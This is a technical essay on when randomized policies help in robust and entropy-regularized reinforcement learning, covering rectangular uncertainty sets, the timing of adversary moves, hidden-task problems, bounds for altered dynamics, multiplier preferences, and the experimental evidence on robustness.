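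Iyengar (2005), in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, established the (s,a)-rectangular case. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, write that both papers assume unrelated choices for different state-action pairs and obtain a deterministic optimal policy. The proof is the calculation above, with each action's lowest permitted reward replaced by its lowest permitted sum of reward and discounted future value.

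The result fails for s-rectangular sets, a term from work by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem that first circulated as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010). *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits them with showing that, with such sets, sometimes every optimal policy is randomized.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example that fits the courier robot if we put a gate in each corridor. The right gate opens with probability p and the left gate with probability 1 − p, and the adversary chooses p. A closed gate sends the robot back to the junction to try again, and each such delay halves the value of what it earns later. "Always left" earns nothing if p = 1, and "always right" earns nothing if p = 0. If the robot goes right with probability x, its worst case is the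 smaller of two numbers:

4(1 − x)/(2 − x) when p = 0, and 2x/(1 + x) when p = 1

They are equal at x = √3 − 1, about 0.732, where the robot guarantees itself 0.845. The resemblance to the softmax policy's 0.731 is a coincidence. Here the robot mostly takes the corridor with the smaller reward, because it needs more attempts there to make up the difference. So linked uncertainty can justify a random policy different from the one that an entropy bonus on the original rewards would produce.

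Robust and entropy-regularized policies can also differ in how many actions they mix. Grand-Clément proves that an agent facing a convex s-rectangular set needs to mix at most d + 1 actions in a state, where d is the dimension of the uncertainty there. The gates have one unknown number, p, so two actions would be enough even if the junction had a hundred corridors. An entropy bonus would give all hundred a positive probability. Mixing that many actions makes sense as a worst-case policy only if the errors can vary in about as many ways as there are actions. The errors in the previous section's robust sets can, but those in a real problem need not.

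Linked changes are also not enough by themselves to give a reason to randomize. In the previous section, "always left" stayed optimal against an adversary who could move the pair of rewards by a straight-line distance of 1, even though the cuts shared a single budget. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) lists several similar results for uncertain dynamics, in which a deterministic policy is optimal for an s-rectangular set under extra conditions.

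### What the adversary knows when it moves

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses to anyone who has noticed. Eysenbach and Levine use the game to explain why a randomized policy should be harder to exploit. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a player who picks each move with probability one third has an expected score of 0 against every opponent, including one who knows these probabilities. This holds only if the opponent chooses before seeing the player's hand. An opponent who sees the hand first wins every round, so randomizing is then no better than always choosing rock.

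The same holds for altered rewards. Suppose the adversary waits until the robot has set off down a corridor and then picks a change from the linked set. If the robot went left, the adversary cuts the left reward by 0.693 and raises the right one, which doesn't help the robot because it is not there. If the robot went right, the adversary does the reverse. The robot receives 1.307 on the left and 0.307 on the right, as if the adversary could make both cuts at once. The right-hand column of the table above gives the guarantees of all three policies against this adversary.

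Linkage and timing are closely related, because a link between two rewards only restrains an adversary who doesn't yet know which of them will count. Grand-Clément makes the connection precise by rewriting robust decision processes as games. An (s,a)-rectangular problem becomes a game in which the agent picks an action and the adversary, having seen it, picks the probabilities of the next state. An s-rectangular problem with a convex set becomes a game in which both move at the same time. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018) similarly describe s-rectangular sets as modelling a weaker adversary who must commit before seeing the action.

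Whether this weaker adversary is a fair model depends on where the errors come from. A designer's mistake in the reward function is made before the robot samples its action, so it cannot depend on which action is sampled. But a thief who watches which corridor the robot takes can respond to that choice, so choosing the corridor at random does not protect against him.

### Whether a coin toss is a hedge

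Even when the error is fixed in advance, it is not obvious that randomizing offers any protection. Before the toss, the robot that doesn't know which corridor pays 2 has an expected payoff of 1.5. After the toss, it is walking down one corridor, which may be the one that pays 1, and it is no better informed than before.

Decision theorists have debated this using a bet that Daniel Ellsberg made famous. An urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a person wins a prize by correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from it. Many people would rather bet on an urn they know is half red, even though they can pick either colour. This dislike of unknown odds is called *ambiguity aversion*. In a 1961 comment titled *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Howard Raiffa replied that such people can remove the unknown odds by tossing a fair coin to choose the colour. If the share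 of red balls is q, the chance of winning is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, whatever q is.

Suppose the person knows only that q is between 0.3 and 0.7, and judges each bet by its worst case. A bet on either color is then worth a 0.3 chance of the prize. Raiffa's calculation averages over the coin first and then takes the worst q, which gives 0.5. If the person instead takes the worst q after the coin has landed, they hold an ordinary bet on red or on black, each worth 0.3, so the average is also 0.3. The two calculations differ only in whether the minimum is outside or inside the average, which is also how the early-moving and late-moving adversaries differ.

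Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey showed in *Uncertainty Aversion and Preference for Randomisation* (1996) that whether an ambiguity-averse person prefers to randomize can depend on which standard framework is used to model the choice. In Anscombe and Aumann's framework, which averages over the coin toss within each possible state of the urn, such a person can strictly prefer to randomize. In a framework like Savage's, which treats the result of the toss as another unknown fact about the world, the ambiguity-averse people Eichberger and Kelsey modelled had no such preference.

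Later work treats the disagreement as a question about the person's beliefs. Kota Saito's *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (2015) shows how to infer from a person's choices whether she believes that randomizing removes the effects of uncertainty. Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang's *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) models a person who thinks that some of the odds are fixed before she acts and the rest afterwards. Randomizing protects her only against the first part. On this view, randomizing can also protect the robot, because a reward error fixed before the draw belongs to the first part.

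A plan made in advance can also conflict with what the robot would choose later. Grand-Clément gives an example with two junctions and one unknown number t between 0 and 1. At the first junction, left gives a reward of 1 − t and right gives −1. At the second, left gives 0 and right gives 2t − 1. If the robot is equally likely to start at either junction, its best plan is to go left at the first and toss a coin at the second. This guarantees an expected reward of 0.25, while every deterministic plan guarantees at most 0. But if the robot finds itself at the second junction and reconsiders, it will go left for a certain 0, because the coin toss now has a worst-case expected reward of −0.5.

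The argument so far applies to agents that judge a policy by its worst case. A robot that assigns probabilities to the possible rewards has no strict reason to randomize. If it thinks the two cases are equally likely, it expects 1.5 from the left corridor, the right corridor or any mixture of the two. If it thinks one case is even slightly more likely, a single corridor is best.

### Hidden tasks and repeated attempts

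Eysenbach and Levine also give a probabilistic argument for randomizing, without an adversary. An agent has to complete one of several tasks but doesn't know which. It keeps trying until it succeeds, and the goal is to keep the expected number of attempts low. Their examples include a cookie hidden in one of two jars and a physician trying treatments for an unknown illness. They call the problem a *meta-POMDP*. A POMDP is a Markov decision process that the agent can only partly observe.

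Let p(i) be the probability that task i is the right one, and π(i) the probability that the agent attempts task i. The agent uses the same π every time. If i is the right task, each attempt succeeds with probability π(i), so the agent needs 1/π(i) attempts on average. The expected number over all tasks is

N(π) = Σᵢ p(i)/π(i)

A policy that never attempts some possible task has an infinite N, which rules out every deterministic policy when two or more tasks are possible. To find the minimum, consider moving a little probability from one task to another. At the best policy no such move can help, so p(i)/π(i)², the rate at which N falls as π(i) rises, must be the same for every task. Therefore

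π(i) = √p(i) / Σⱼ √p(j)

and the minimum is (Σᵢ √p(i))².

For two tasks with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the square roots are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the agent should attempt the likelier task two thirds of the time. It then needs 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 attempts on average. An agent that matches the probabilities, attempting the first task 80% of the time, needs 0.8/0.8 + 0.2/0.2 = 2. An agent that tosses a coin also needs 2. With n possible tasks, matching the probabilities and choosing uniformly both take n attempts on average, whatever the probabilities are.

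In Eysenbach and Levine's own problem, matching the probabilities is no better than ignoring them, which weakens one of their suggestions. They begin with evidence that people and many animals choose each option in proportion to what it yields, and they propose that handling uncertainty well may have helped such creatures survive.

The square-root policy is a softmax, which connects it to entropy regularization. If the agent receives a reward of ½ log p(i) for attempting task i, the entropy-regularized optimum at temperature α = 1 is proportional to exp(½ log p(i)) = √p(i). A reward of log p(i) with α = 2 gives the same policy. With that reward and α = 1, the optimal policy would instead attempt each task i with probability p(i).

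The same policy is best under both objectives, but their values for other policies can differ widely. In the example, the best policy has an entropy-regularized score of 0.294, and always attempting the likelier task has a score of −0.112. The gap is modest, but the second policy has an infinite expected number of attempts. Eysenbach and Levine bound the difference between the objectives only for policies whose probabilities stay within a fixed ratio of a target distribution.

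For longer problems, they treat a task as a whole sequence of states and actions, and an attempt as an entire episode. If some policy produces each sequence with probability proportional to √p, then that policy is the entropy-regularized optimum for some reward function. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't show how to find this function. It is easier to find when success depends only on the final state and action, because the agent can receive half the log of the target probability at the last step and nothing before.

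They checked the result on ten randomly generated problems with five options each. The agent had to learn the rewards ½ log p(i) from noisy observations, and its expected number of attempts converged to the minimum. This confirms the algebra, but because they supplied the reward that the theory requires, it does not show that an ordinary reward function would lead an agent to solve a hidden-task problem.

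### What memory would do instead

The agent in this argument may repeat an attempt that has just failed. When the two tasks have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, it tries the likelier one with probability 2/3 on every attempt, even after that task has failed. An agent that remembers its failures can try the likelier task first and switch if it fails, which takes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 attempts on average, against 1.8 for the best policy without memory. With ten equally likely tasks, memory reduces the average from 10 attempts to 5.5.

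An agent with memory does not need randomness. Once the state includes a record of what has failed, the problem is an ordinary decision process, and trying the tasks in order of probability is a deterministic optimal policy. Randomness makes up for information that a memoryless agent has discarded. Eysenbach and Levine's physician is an agent with memory, since they describe her as recommending *another* medication when the first one fails.

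They call the assumption of no memory "admittedly strong" and defend it as realistic where failing at one task gives no information about the true one. In their model, however, a failed attempt always rules out the task attempted. The defence works better if the right choice often fails too. Suppose each dose of the correct medicine has only a 1% chance of curing the patient. The best policy without memory then needs 180 doses on average. A physician who keeps records should give the likelier medicine about 138 times and then alternate between the two, which takes about 167 doses on average. Memory saves a third of the attempts in the original problem but only about 7% here, so randomizing without it is nearly as good, although the best policy overall is still deterministic.

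Memory can also replace randomness against an adversary. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0. The adversary decides once, at the start, which action leads to the good state. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the best guarantees are as follows.

| | Without memory | With memory |
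|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0 | 3.84 |
| Randomized | 2.37 | 4.29 |

An agent with memory learns from the first outcome which action is good, so it gains only 0.45 from tossing a coin, all of it on the first choice. This depends on the adversary having just two options. If the adversary can make each action lead to the good state half the time, the agent learns nothing useful from past outcomes, and the best guarantee falls to 2.37, the same as for a memoryless coin toss.

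## Randomness as protection against altered dynamics

An adversary who changes only the rewards leaves the dynamics as expected, but in practice a robot's dynamics may also change, as when a floor gets slippery or a load gets heavier. In Theorem 4.2 of Eysenbach and Levine (2021), an adversary replaces the dynamics p with altered dynamics p′ from a robust set. The theorem gives a lower bound on the reward a policy then earns. This bound rises with the policy's entropy-regularized score, but the score uses a different reward function from the one the bound applies to.

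### The terms of the theorem

An episode lasts T steps and every reward r(s, a) is positive. From r, Eysenbach and Levine construct a *pessimistic reward*:

r̄(s, a) = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H[s′|s, a]

Because of the logarithm, small rewards lower a policy's score a lot, while large rewards raise it only a little. The term H[s′|s, a] is the entropy of the next state under the original dynamics, so the agent gains by taking actions with unpredictable results. Eysenbach and Levine expect this to make the agent harder to exploit. If all actions have equally unpredictable results, the term is constant and the designer can ignore it. Otherwise, computing it requires a model of the dynamics.

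The robust set depends on a divergence between p and p′, which has one term for each state that the agent visits:

d(s) = log Σₐ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a)/p′(s′|s, a)

A term is large if p′ makes a likely transition rare. The adversary may choose any p′ for which the sum of these terms over an episode, averaged over episodes under the original dynamics, is at most ε. It can therefore make large changes in a few states or small changes in many.

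The theorem states that for some ε, at α = 1,

min over p′ of E_p′[ Σₜ ( r + H(π) ) ] ≥ exp( E_p[ Σₜ ( r̄ + H(π) ) ] + log T )

A corollary extends this to an adversary who also alters rewards. The left side contains reward plus entropy, which equals the worst case over altered rewards by the earlier theorem.

### From altered rewards to altered dynamics

The proof turns the new adversary into the old one. Let R be the total reward of an episode, and let Δ = log(p/p′) for each transition. An average over episodes under p′ equals an average under p in which each episode has the weight exp(−ΣₜΔₜ). The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

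log E_p′[R] ≥ E_p[ log R − Σₜ Δₜ ]

Applying the same inequality to the T rewards inside R gives log R ≥ log T + (1/T) Σₜ log r. The altered dynamics now appear only as an amount Δ that the adversary subtracts at each step, as if it were lowering the reward.

In the reward theorem, the adversary tried to predict the agent's action. Here it has to predict the action and the next state together, and the cross-entropy argument gives

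−E_p[ Σₜ Δₜ ] ≥ E_p[ Σₜ ( H(π) + H[s′|s, a] ) ] − ε

The joint entropy of action and next state is the sum of the two entropies in brackets. The first is the entropy bonus and the second goes into the pessimistic reward. Putting the pieces together,

E_p′[R] ≥ exp( E_p[ Σₜ ( r̄ + H(π) ) ] + log T − ε )

The printed theorem lacks the −ε because of the same mistake as in the 2021 reward theorem. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) keep the −ε in a closely related bound in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, and say that earlier formulations neglected either the temperature or the adversary's budget.

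### A slippery floor

A two-step delivery shows how much the missing constant matters. At the junction, either corridor earns 1 and leads to a dry loading bay with probability 0.9 or a wet one with probability 0.1. The robot then chooses between two ramps, each of which earns 3 if the bay is dry and 1 if it is wet. Every policy has an expected total of 3.8. Suppose the adversary can change only how often each corridor leads to the wet bay, and has a budget of log 8 = 2.079, just enough for the set to include the original floor.

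| Policy | Reward on the original floor | True worst case | Lower bound with −ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss at junction and ramps | 3.8 | 3.00 | 2.27 |
| Coin toss at junction only | 3.8 | 3.00 | 1.13 |
| No randomness | 3.8 | 2.81 | 0.57 |

Without the −ε, the bound for the first policy would be 18.2, although no delivery can earn more than 4.

Tossing a coin at the junction raises the worst case from 2.81 to 3.00. The divergence adds up the changes to both corridors, so the adversary has to split its budget between them if the robot randomizes, but can use nearly all of it on one if the robot always goes left. This link between the actions is a reason to randomize. Tossing a coin at the ramps gives no protection, yet it doubles the bound from 1.13 to 2.27. A policy that maximizes the bound will therefore randomize even where randomness is useless.

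The next-state entropy can also be misleading. A delivery through a third corridor that always led to the dry bay would earn 4 instead of 3.8. But that corridor's total pessimistic reward would be only 0.549, compared with 0.819 for a slippery corridor, because its next state would be predictable.

The divergence is also a strange measure of distance, because a changed floor can be closer to the original than the original is to itself. At the junction, the original floor has a divergence of log 4 from itself, while a floor that leads to the wet bay a quarter of the time has a divergence of log 3.2. The sum of p/p′ has the same form as the expected number of attempts in the hidden-task problem, so it is also smallest when p′ is proportional to the square root of p (here 3 to 1).

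### The budget and the policy's entropy

The theorem would be worthless if the ε it guarantees were tiny. Lemma 4.3 addresses this for discrete actions by setting ε to T times the average of the policy's entropy plus a term for the unpredictability of the next state under p′. The second term cannot be negative when states are discrete, so ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that the theorem is not vacuous and that a designer can enlarge the robust set by raising the temperature.

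That lower bound on ε is too small to support the first conclusion. For any single action, the sum of p/p′ over next states is at least 1, so with n actions d(s) is at least log n, while the policy's entropy is at most log n. A budget equal to the policy's entropy therefore allows no dynamics at all, unless the policy is uniform and the dynamics are deterministic. In the delivery example, the policy with two coin tosses has a total entropy of 1.386, but any floor the adversary could choose requires a budget of at least 1.856. The lemma's exact expression for ε could be larger, but its derivation leaves out the requirement that the altered probabilities sum to 1, and without that requirement ε could take any value.

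With the −ε restored, the bound holds for every ε, so the designer can choose one. A larger ε admits more dynamics but lowers the guarantee. If the policy gains one nat of entropy without losing pessimistic reward, ε can increase by one without changing the guarantee.

### How large a shift a budget allows

Eysenbach and Levine work through one example with continuous states. States and actions are numbers between −10 and 10, and the next state follows a Gaussian distribution with mean As + Ba and standard deviation 1. The adversary moves the mean by β and raises the standard deviation to √2.

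Let x be the distance of the next state from its original mean. The ratio of the two densities is

p/p′ = √2 exp( −x²/2 + (x − β)²/4 ) = √2 exp(β²/2) exp( −(x + β)²/4 )

The last factor integrates to √(4π) if x can take any value, and integrating over actions multiplies the result by 20, the width of their range. The divergence per step is therefore

d = ½β² + ½ log(8π) + log 20 = ½β² + 4.608

The paper has log(8√π) where the expression here has ½ log(8π), so its constant is 5.648. Appendix A.7 wrongly starts with a factor of 2 instead of √2, then simplifies 2√(4π) to 8√π instead of 4√π. The main text also compares the result with ε, although the set it uses allows only ε/T per step.

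With these corrections, the largest shift is β = √( 2(ε/T − 4.608) ).

| Budget per step (ε/T) | Largest shift | Largest shift with the printed constant |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | none | none |
| 5 | 0.89 | none |
| 6 | 1.67 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 3.28 | 2.95 |

For large budgets, the shift grows with the square root of the budget. A plain-language summary of the paper by Eysenbach and Levine describes the set as all shifts smaller than ε, which would allow far larger shifts.

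The constant accounts for most of the budget. The policy's entropy cannot exceed log 20 = 2.996 per step, so a budget of that size would exclude even β = 0. According to the appendix, the divergence would be infinite if the adversary kept the original variance. It is therefore also infinite for the original dynamics if states can take any value. If states stay between −10 and 10, the original dynamics have a divergence of log 400 = 5.99 per step. A budget of 5 per step thus covers a shift of 0.89 with doubled variance but excludes the dynamics on which the agent trained.

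### What the bound does not cover

Running an entropy-regularized algorithm on an ordinary reward gives a guarantee for a different reward. If we ignore the next-state entropy, training on a reward g gives a bound for the reward exp(T g), where T is the number of steps in the task. In a ten-step task, if two training rewards differ by 1, the corresponding rewards in the bound differ by a factor of about 22,000.

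A designer who starts with the reward to be protected has the opposite problem, because dividing its logarithm by T makes differences in reward small relative to the entropy bonus. With T = 100, the pessimistic reward for an action that earns 3 is only 0.011 higher than for one that earns 1. If the two actions had the same consequences, an agent with α = 1 would choose the better one 50.3% of the time.

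The bound cannot be made into an equality of the kind that holds for rewards. Ashlag and colleagues show this with a constant reward. If every step earns the same amount, changing the dynamics cannot change the total, so the worst case equals the original reward, and a nonzero entropy bonus would make the two sides differ. The same argument rules out every nonzero regularizer that depends only on the policy and the original dynamics, if the robust set also ignores the reward. A regularizer that exactly captures altered dynamics has to depend on the reward, because altered dynamics matter only when some states are better than others.

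Ashlag and colleagues also derive a bound from *state entropy*, which measures how widely the agent spreads its visits over states. Adding policy entropy at the same temperature leaves the robust set unchanged and can only lower that bound. They don't claim that their bound is tight, and they accept that policy entropy may still help in practice. *Single Agent Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bus Fleet Control* (2025) is less careful, relying on Theorem 4.2 to justify using soft actor-critic and calling the result a "tight lower bound". In the delivery example, the bound for the policy without randomness was 0.57, but that policy's true worst case was 2.81.

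Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their robust set is neither a KL set nor the set used in H-infinity control, an engineering method for limiting the effect of the worst disturbance, and that entropy regularization may not protect against the changes those sets allow. A KL set limits D(p′‖p), which is infinite if p′ allows a transition that was impossible under p, so a KL adversary can remove transitions but not add them. Eysenbach and Levine's divergence is infinite in the opposite case, when p′ rules out a transition that was possible, so their adversary can add transitions but not remove them. Neither set includes a new wall across a corridor where the robot used to move forward with certainty, because the wall replaces the only possible transition with a new one.

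### An adversary who pays to change the dynamics

Economists have a standard model of a decision maker who distrusts the dynamics. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, describe someone who fears that the data come from a perturbed version of their model, with relative entropy (another name for KL divergence) limiting the perturbation. In Hansen and Sargent's *multiplier preferences*, the adversary may choose any p′ but must pay the decision maker θ for each nat of divergence from p. If V is the payoff, the decision maker values it at

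min over p′ of ( E_p′[V] + θ D(p′‖p) ) = −θ log E_p[ exp(−V/θ) ]

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) gives the derivation, which is the softmax calculation with the sign reversed. The adversary does best by making p′ proportional to p exp(−V/θ), which moves probability towards low-value outcomes. This is a soft minimum over outcomes, whereas the soft value is a soft maximum over actions.

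Suppose an agent can take a safe payoff of 1, or a gamble that pays 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's mean is 0.4. At θ = 1 its value is

−log( 0.9 + 0.1 × exp(−4) ) = 0.103

The adversary cuts the chance of winning from 10% to 0.2%. The expected payoff is then 0.008, and the adversary's penalty of 0.095 makes up the rest of the gamble's value. At θ = 10, the penalty for changing the odds is higher, and the gamble is worth 0.335. As θ grows without limit, the value approaches the mean, consistent with the general result in *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) that multiplier preferences approach expected utility.

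Here the safe payoff is better even without an adversary. If the prize is 20 instead of 4, the gamble's mean rises to 2, but its value at θ = 1 is still only 0.105. No prize could raise it above −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105, the penalty the adversary incurs for ruling out a win altogether. The table compares this agent with an entropy-regularized one.

| Penalties in the objective | Probability of gambling, prize 4 | Probability of gambling, prize 20 |
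|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Entropy bonus on actions (α = 1) | 0.354 | 0.731 |
| KL cost for changing the dynamics (θ = 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.290 | 0.290 |

The KL penalty makes the agent cautious about outcomes but gives it no reason to randomize. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023) prove this for longer problems in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*. They show that some deterministic policy is always optimal when the adversary is penalized separately for each state and action. The last row combines the two penalties, with separate weights for the policy and the dynamics, as Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*. The penalty on the dynamics sets the value of each action. The penalty on the policy turns those values into a softmax and is the only source of the policy's randomness.

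Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, derived multiplier preferences from axioms about choice, the kind of foundation that Eysenbach and Levine found missing for the entropy-regularized objective. According to *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026), multiplier preferences are used throughout macroeconomics and finance.

An entropy bonus can even make an agent less cautious. Ashlag and colleagues prove that, at any temperature, it can worsen the average of an agent's worst outcomes by any amount. Their construction offers two options with nearly equal means, one safe and the other with a rare but severe loss. For instance, suppose the safe option pays 1 and the gamble wins 12 with probability 0.9 and loses 98 otherwise, so that its mean is also 1. An entropy-regularized agent compares only the means, so it picks each option half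 the time and loses 98 one time in twenty. With multiplier preferences at θ = 1, an agent would value the gamble at −95.7 and always take the safe payoff.

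## What experiments show about robustness

The lower bound for altered dynamics is too loose to show how well an entropy-regularized policy performs when a floor gets slippery or a load gets heavier. To find out, several groups have trained policies with and without an entropy bonus and then changed the task. An entropy-trained policy might do better for several reasons. It may act randomly at deployment, so that no single change defeats every attempt. It may have learned several routes to the goal, some of which stay open. Or it may have learned from noise during training to avoid danger, and should then do just as well with its randomness switched off. The courier robot would have a reason to turn right only if randomness helps at deployment.

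### New obstacles, moved holes and heavier robots

Later work builds on experiments that Eysenbach and Levine ran in 2021. In one, a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal across an empty table. After training, they placed three blocks, each 3 cm wide, about midway between the puck's starting point and the goal. The policy trained by standard reinforcement learning always pushed the puck along the same route and almost always hit the blocks. The policy trained with entropy regularization used many routes and often got the puck past them.

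| Task | What changed after training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a puck | Three blocks in the way | Entropy-trained policy often gets past; the other almost never does |
| Pushing a puck | Puck jumps in a random direction after 20 steps | Only the highest temperature copes with large jumps |
| Pressing a button | Button appears nearer or farther away | Entropy-trained policy does better |
| Inserting a peg | Hole moves to the worst place at a given distance | Only the entropy-trained policy succeeds at 1.5 and 2 cm |
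| Simulated locomotion | Robot has a different mass | A high temperature matches or beats two methods built for robustness |

In the peg test, both policies nearly always succeeded when the hole moved less than 1.5 cm, and neither succeeded when it moved more than 2 cm.

The two rival methods in the changed-mass experiments came from Tessler and colleagues, who train a policy against an adversary that interferes with its actions. Eysenbach and Levine used five training runs and 30 test episodes per policy. Soft actor-critic is newer than the algorithm underlying the rivals, so any advantage might not come from the entropy bonus. To check this, Eysenbach and Levine gave the rivals larger networks, a second value estimate or more exploration noise. These changes helped little, except that larger networks made one rival the best method for the heaviest one-legged hoppers. Comparison with soft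 actor-critic using a very small entropy bonus tests the effect of the bonus more directly, and they conclude from their experiments that only relatively large temperatures give robustness.

What counts as a large temperature depends on the task. The experiments used 0.01 for the blocks and 10 for the button. Such different values can work because the best policy depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature. A designer therefore has to search for a useful temperature, and the range of useful values may be narrow. In a test of ordinary performance, *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that a small entropy bonus made almost no difference, while a large one ruined the policy by making it too random.

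The paper is unclear about which baseline it used for the blocks and the button. The main text names TD3, a standard algorithm that learns a deterministic policy, but the appendix describes soft actor-critic with its temperature set to almost zero (0.00001 for the blocks). The second would be the better control, because the two policies would differ only in the entropy bonus. There is also less evidence for the button, which had 10 test episodes compared with 100 for the blocks.

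Eysenbach and Levine explain the results by arguing that a policy that takes different routes on different attempts will sometimes take one that is still open. This explanation holds only if the policy has learned several routes and still acts randomly at deployment. It fits the earlier analysis of linked changes. If an obstacle can block either of two routes but not both, a policy that chooses between them by coin toss still succeeds half the time, whichever route is blocked.

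The peg result may have a simpler explanation. An attempt lasts up to 200 steps and ends as soon as the peg is in the hole, so a policy that keeps making small random movements could find a displaced hole by trial and error, while a deterministic one might keep pressing on the same spot. As in the hidden-task problem, an arm with memory could instead search systematically, without randomness.

Eysenbach and Levine also tested whether adding noise to an ordinary policy gives the same benefit. An agent had to cross a two-dimensional space, passing close to penalized regions early on. The entropy-trained policy had little randomness near these regions and more in the second half of the trip. When an L-shaped obstacle was added, this policy often got around it, while the ordinary policy always hit it. Adding the same amount of random noise to every action could also get the ordinary policy around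 the obstacle, but only if it entered the penalized regions. The benefit evidently depends on where the policy is random as well as on how random it is.

### How closely the tests match the theorems

Most of these tests illustrate robustness without testing the theorem about altered dynamics. The theorem gives a guarantee for a reward if the policy trains on a pessimistic version of it, but the experiments trained on the tasks' usual rewards. The theorem also assumes that the next state has finite entropy. These physics simulators are deterministic, and when states are continuous, a deterministic outcome has an entropy of minus infinity. The theorem's measure of distance between the original and altered dynamics is also infinite here, because a heavier robot never ends a step exactly where the original robot would.

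According to the appendix, Eysenbach and Levine's button test shifted the robot's observation of the button. The test did not change the dynamics or the reward, and neither theorem covers errors in perception.

The peg test comes closest to the theory in one respect, because a search algorithm looked for the worst hole position for each policy separately. But it searched over distances in centimetres, and the theorem doesn't define its robust set that way. The displaced-puck result agrees with the theory's prediction that a higher temperature gives more protection. Any account in which noise helps would predict the same, so this result doesn't favour the theorem over simpler explanations.

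### Changed rewards

Eysenbach and Levine tested the theorem about altered rewards directly. On four simulated control tasks, they compared soft actor-critic with two other algorithms, one that trains a stochastic policy without an entropy bonus and one that trains against a changing worst-case reward. They scored each policy on the worst reward in the theorem's set, r − log π. Over five training runs, soft actor-critic and the algorithm without a bonus both did well on the original reward, but only soft actor-critic did well on the worst-case reward.

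This result was almost inevitable, because a policy's expected score on r − log π is its reward plus its entropy, and soft actor-critic trains on the same sum with a weight of 0.2 on the entropy. The experiment confirms that the algorithm can optimize its own objective on these tasks, but it doesn't test errors that a designer might actually make in writing a reward function.

A smaller experiment in the appendix is more informative. Eysenbach and Levine generated ten problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions, and scored a policy by its lowest expected reward across the five functions. They computed a pessimistic reward from these functions, using the method described earlier, and found its entropy-regularized optimum. With the best achievable score set to 1, this policy averaged 0.91. A uniformly random policy averaged 0.60, and a policy that assumed the lowest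 possible reward for each action separately averaged 0.56. Each problem is a single decision, with no routes to learn and no dangers to avoid, so the advantage over a deterministic policy can only come from randomness at deployment. The result depends on knowing the possible reward functions in advance.

Liu and colleagues also tested robustness to reward errors. Their baseline is proximal policy optimization with an entropy bonus. They improve on it by using *potential-based shaping* to remove any part of the reward that cannot affect how policies rank. Shaping gives every state a score and adds to each reward the discounted score of the next state minus the score of the current one. Over a whole episode, these additions add up to the same total for every policy.

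This raised the entropy-regularized return on the original reward, averaged over five training runs, from 2,905 to 3,215 for a hopper and from 2,862 to 3,386 for a two-legged walker. It also raised the return of another running robot from 1,583 to 3,288 when a KL penalty was used in place of the entropy bonus.

By the paper's lemma, shaping changes every policy's total by the same constant, so the regularized objective has the same best policy and the same guarantee before and after shaping. The improvement must therefore come from easier training, not from a more robust objective.

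In their test with faulty rewards, the entropy bonus clearly did not prevent poor performance. They added random shifts to the reward during training, which could reward walking backwards, and then scored the policies on the original reward. With large shifts, the walker's return with the entropy bonus was −260, and removing the redundant part of the reward only improved this to −188. The main comparisons do not include proximal policy optimization without any regularizer, so we can't tell whether the bonus reduced the damage.

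### When an obstacle blocks the usual path

Eysenbach and Levine's entropy-trained policy often got around the blocks on the table. In a similar test, Ashlag and colleagues found that a policy trained with a bonus for state entropy, the spread of the agent's visits over states, often went around the blocks and succeeded substantially more often than one trained with action entropy. They also used three 3 cm blocks, but placed them about 20 cm from where Eysenbach and Levine had, and counted a trial as a success if the puck ended within 0.1 of the goal. They trained each type of policy 25 times and tested it over 200 episodes.

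They suggest that action entropy tends to add noise around one dominant path, while state entropy favours several different paths. For example, suppose the puck moves 1 mm to the left or right at each of 100 steps. If the policy chooses a direction independently at each step, the puck typically ends up about 10 mm to one side. If it chooses one direction and keeps to it, the puck ends up 100 mm to one side, far enough to pass a large obstacle.

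In principle, an entropy-regularized policy can also choose between whole routes, because its soft values take later steps into account. But it rarely chooses a route much worse than the best one. If two routes allow equal randomness along the way and one earns 5 less total reward, the policy takes the worse route 0.7% of the time at α = 1 and 27% of the time at α = 5.

Ashlag and colleagues gave each method the largest bonus that lowered performance on the original task by less than 5%, which may partly explain why their result disagrees with the earlier one. Action entropy might have done better at a higher temperature, though with a larger drop in performance on the original task. They also used proximal policy optimization instead of soft actor-critic, so the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

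An eight-by-eight grid gave more freedom to vary the type of change. The agent learned to go from one corner to the opposite one, then faced one of three changes.

| Change to the grid | Result |
|---|---|
| A wall six cells long | State entropy clearly best |
| Seven single blocks at random positions | Both kinds of entropy help, action entropy slightly more |
| Goal moved to a random cell | Action entropy helps, state entropy helps more |

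Random steps can take an agent around scattered blocks, which require only small detours, but a long wall requires a sustained change of direction. When the goal moves, the agent has to search for it, and a policy that visits more of the grid is more likely to find it.

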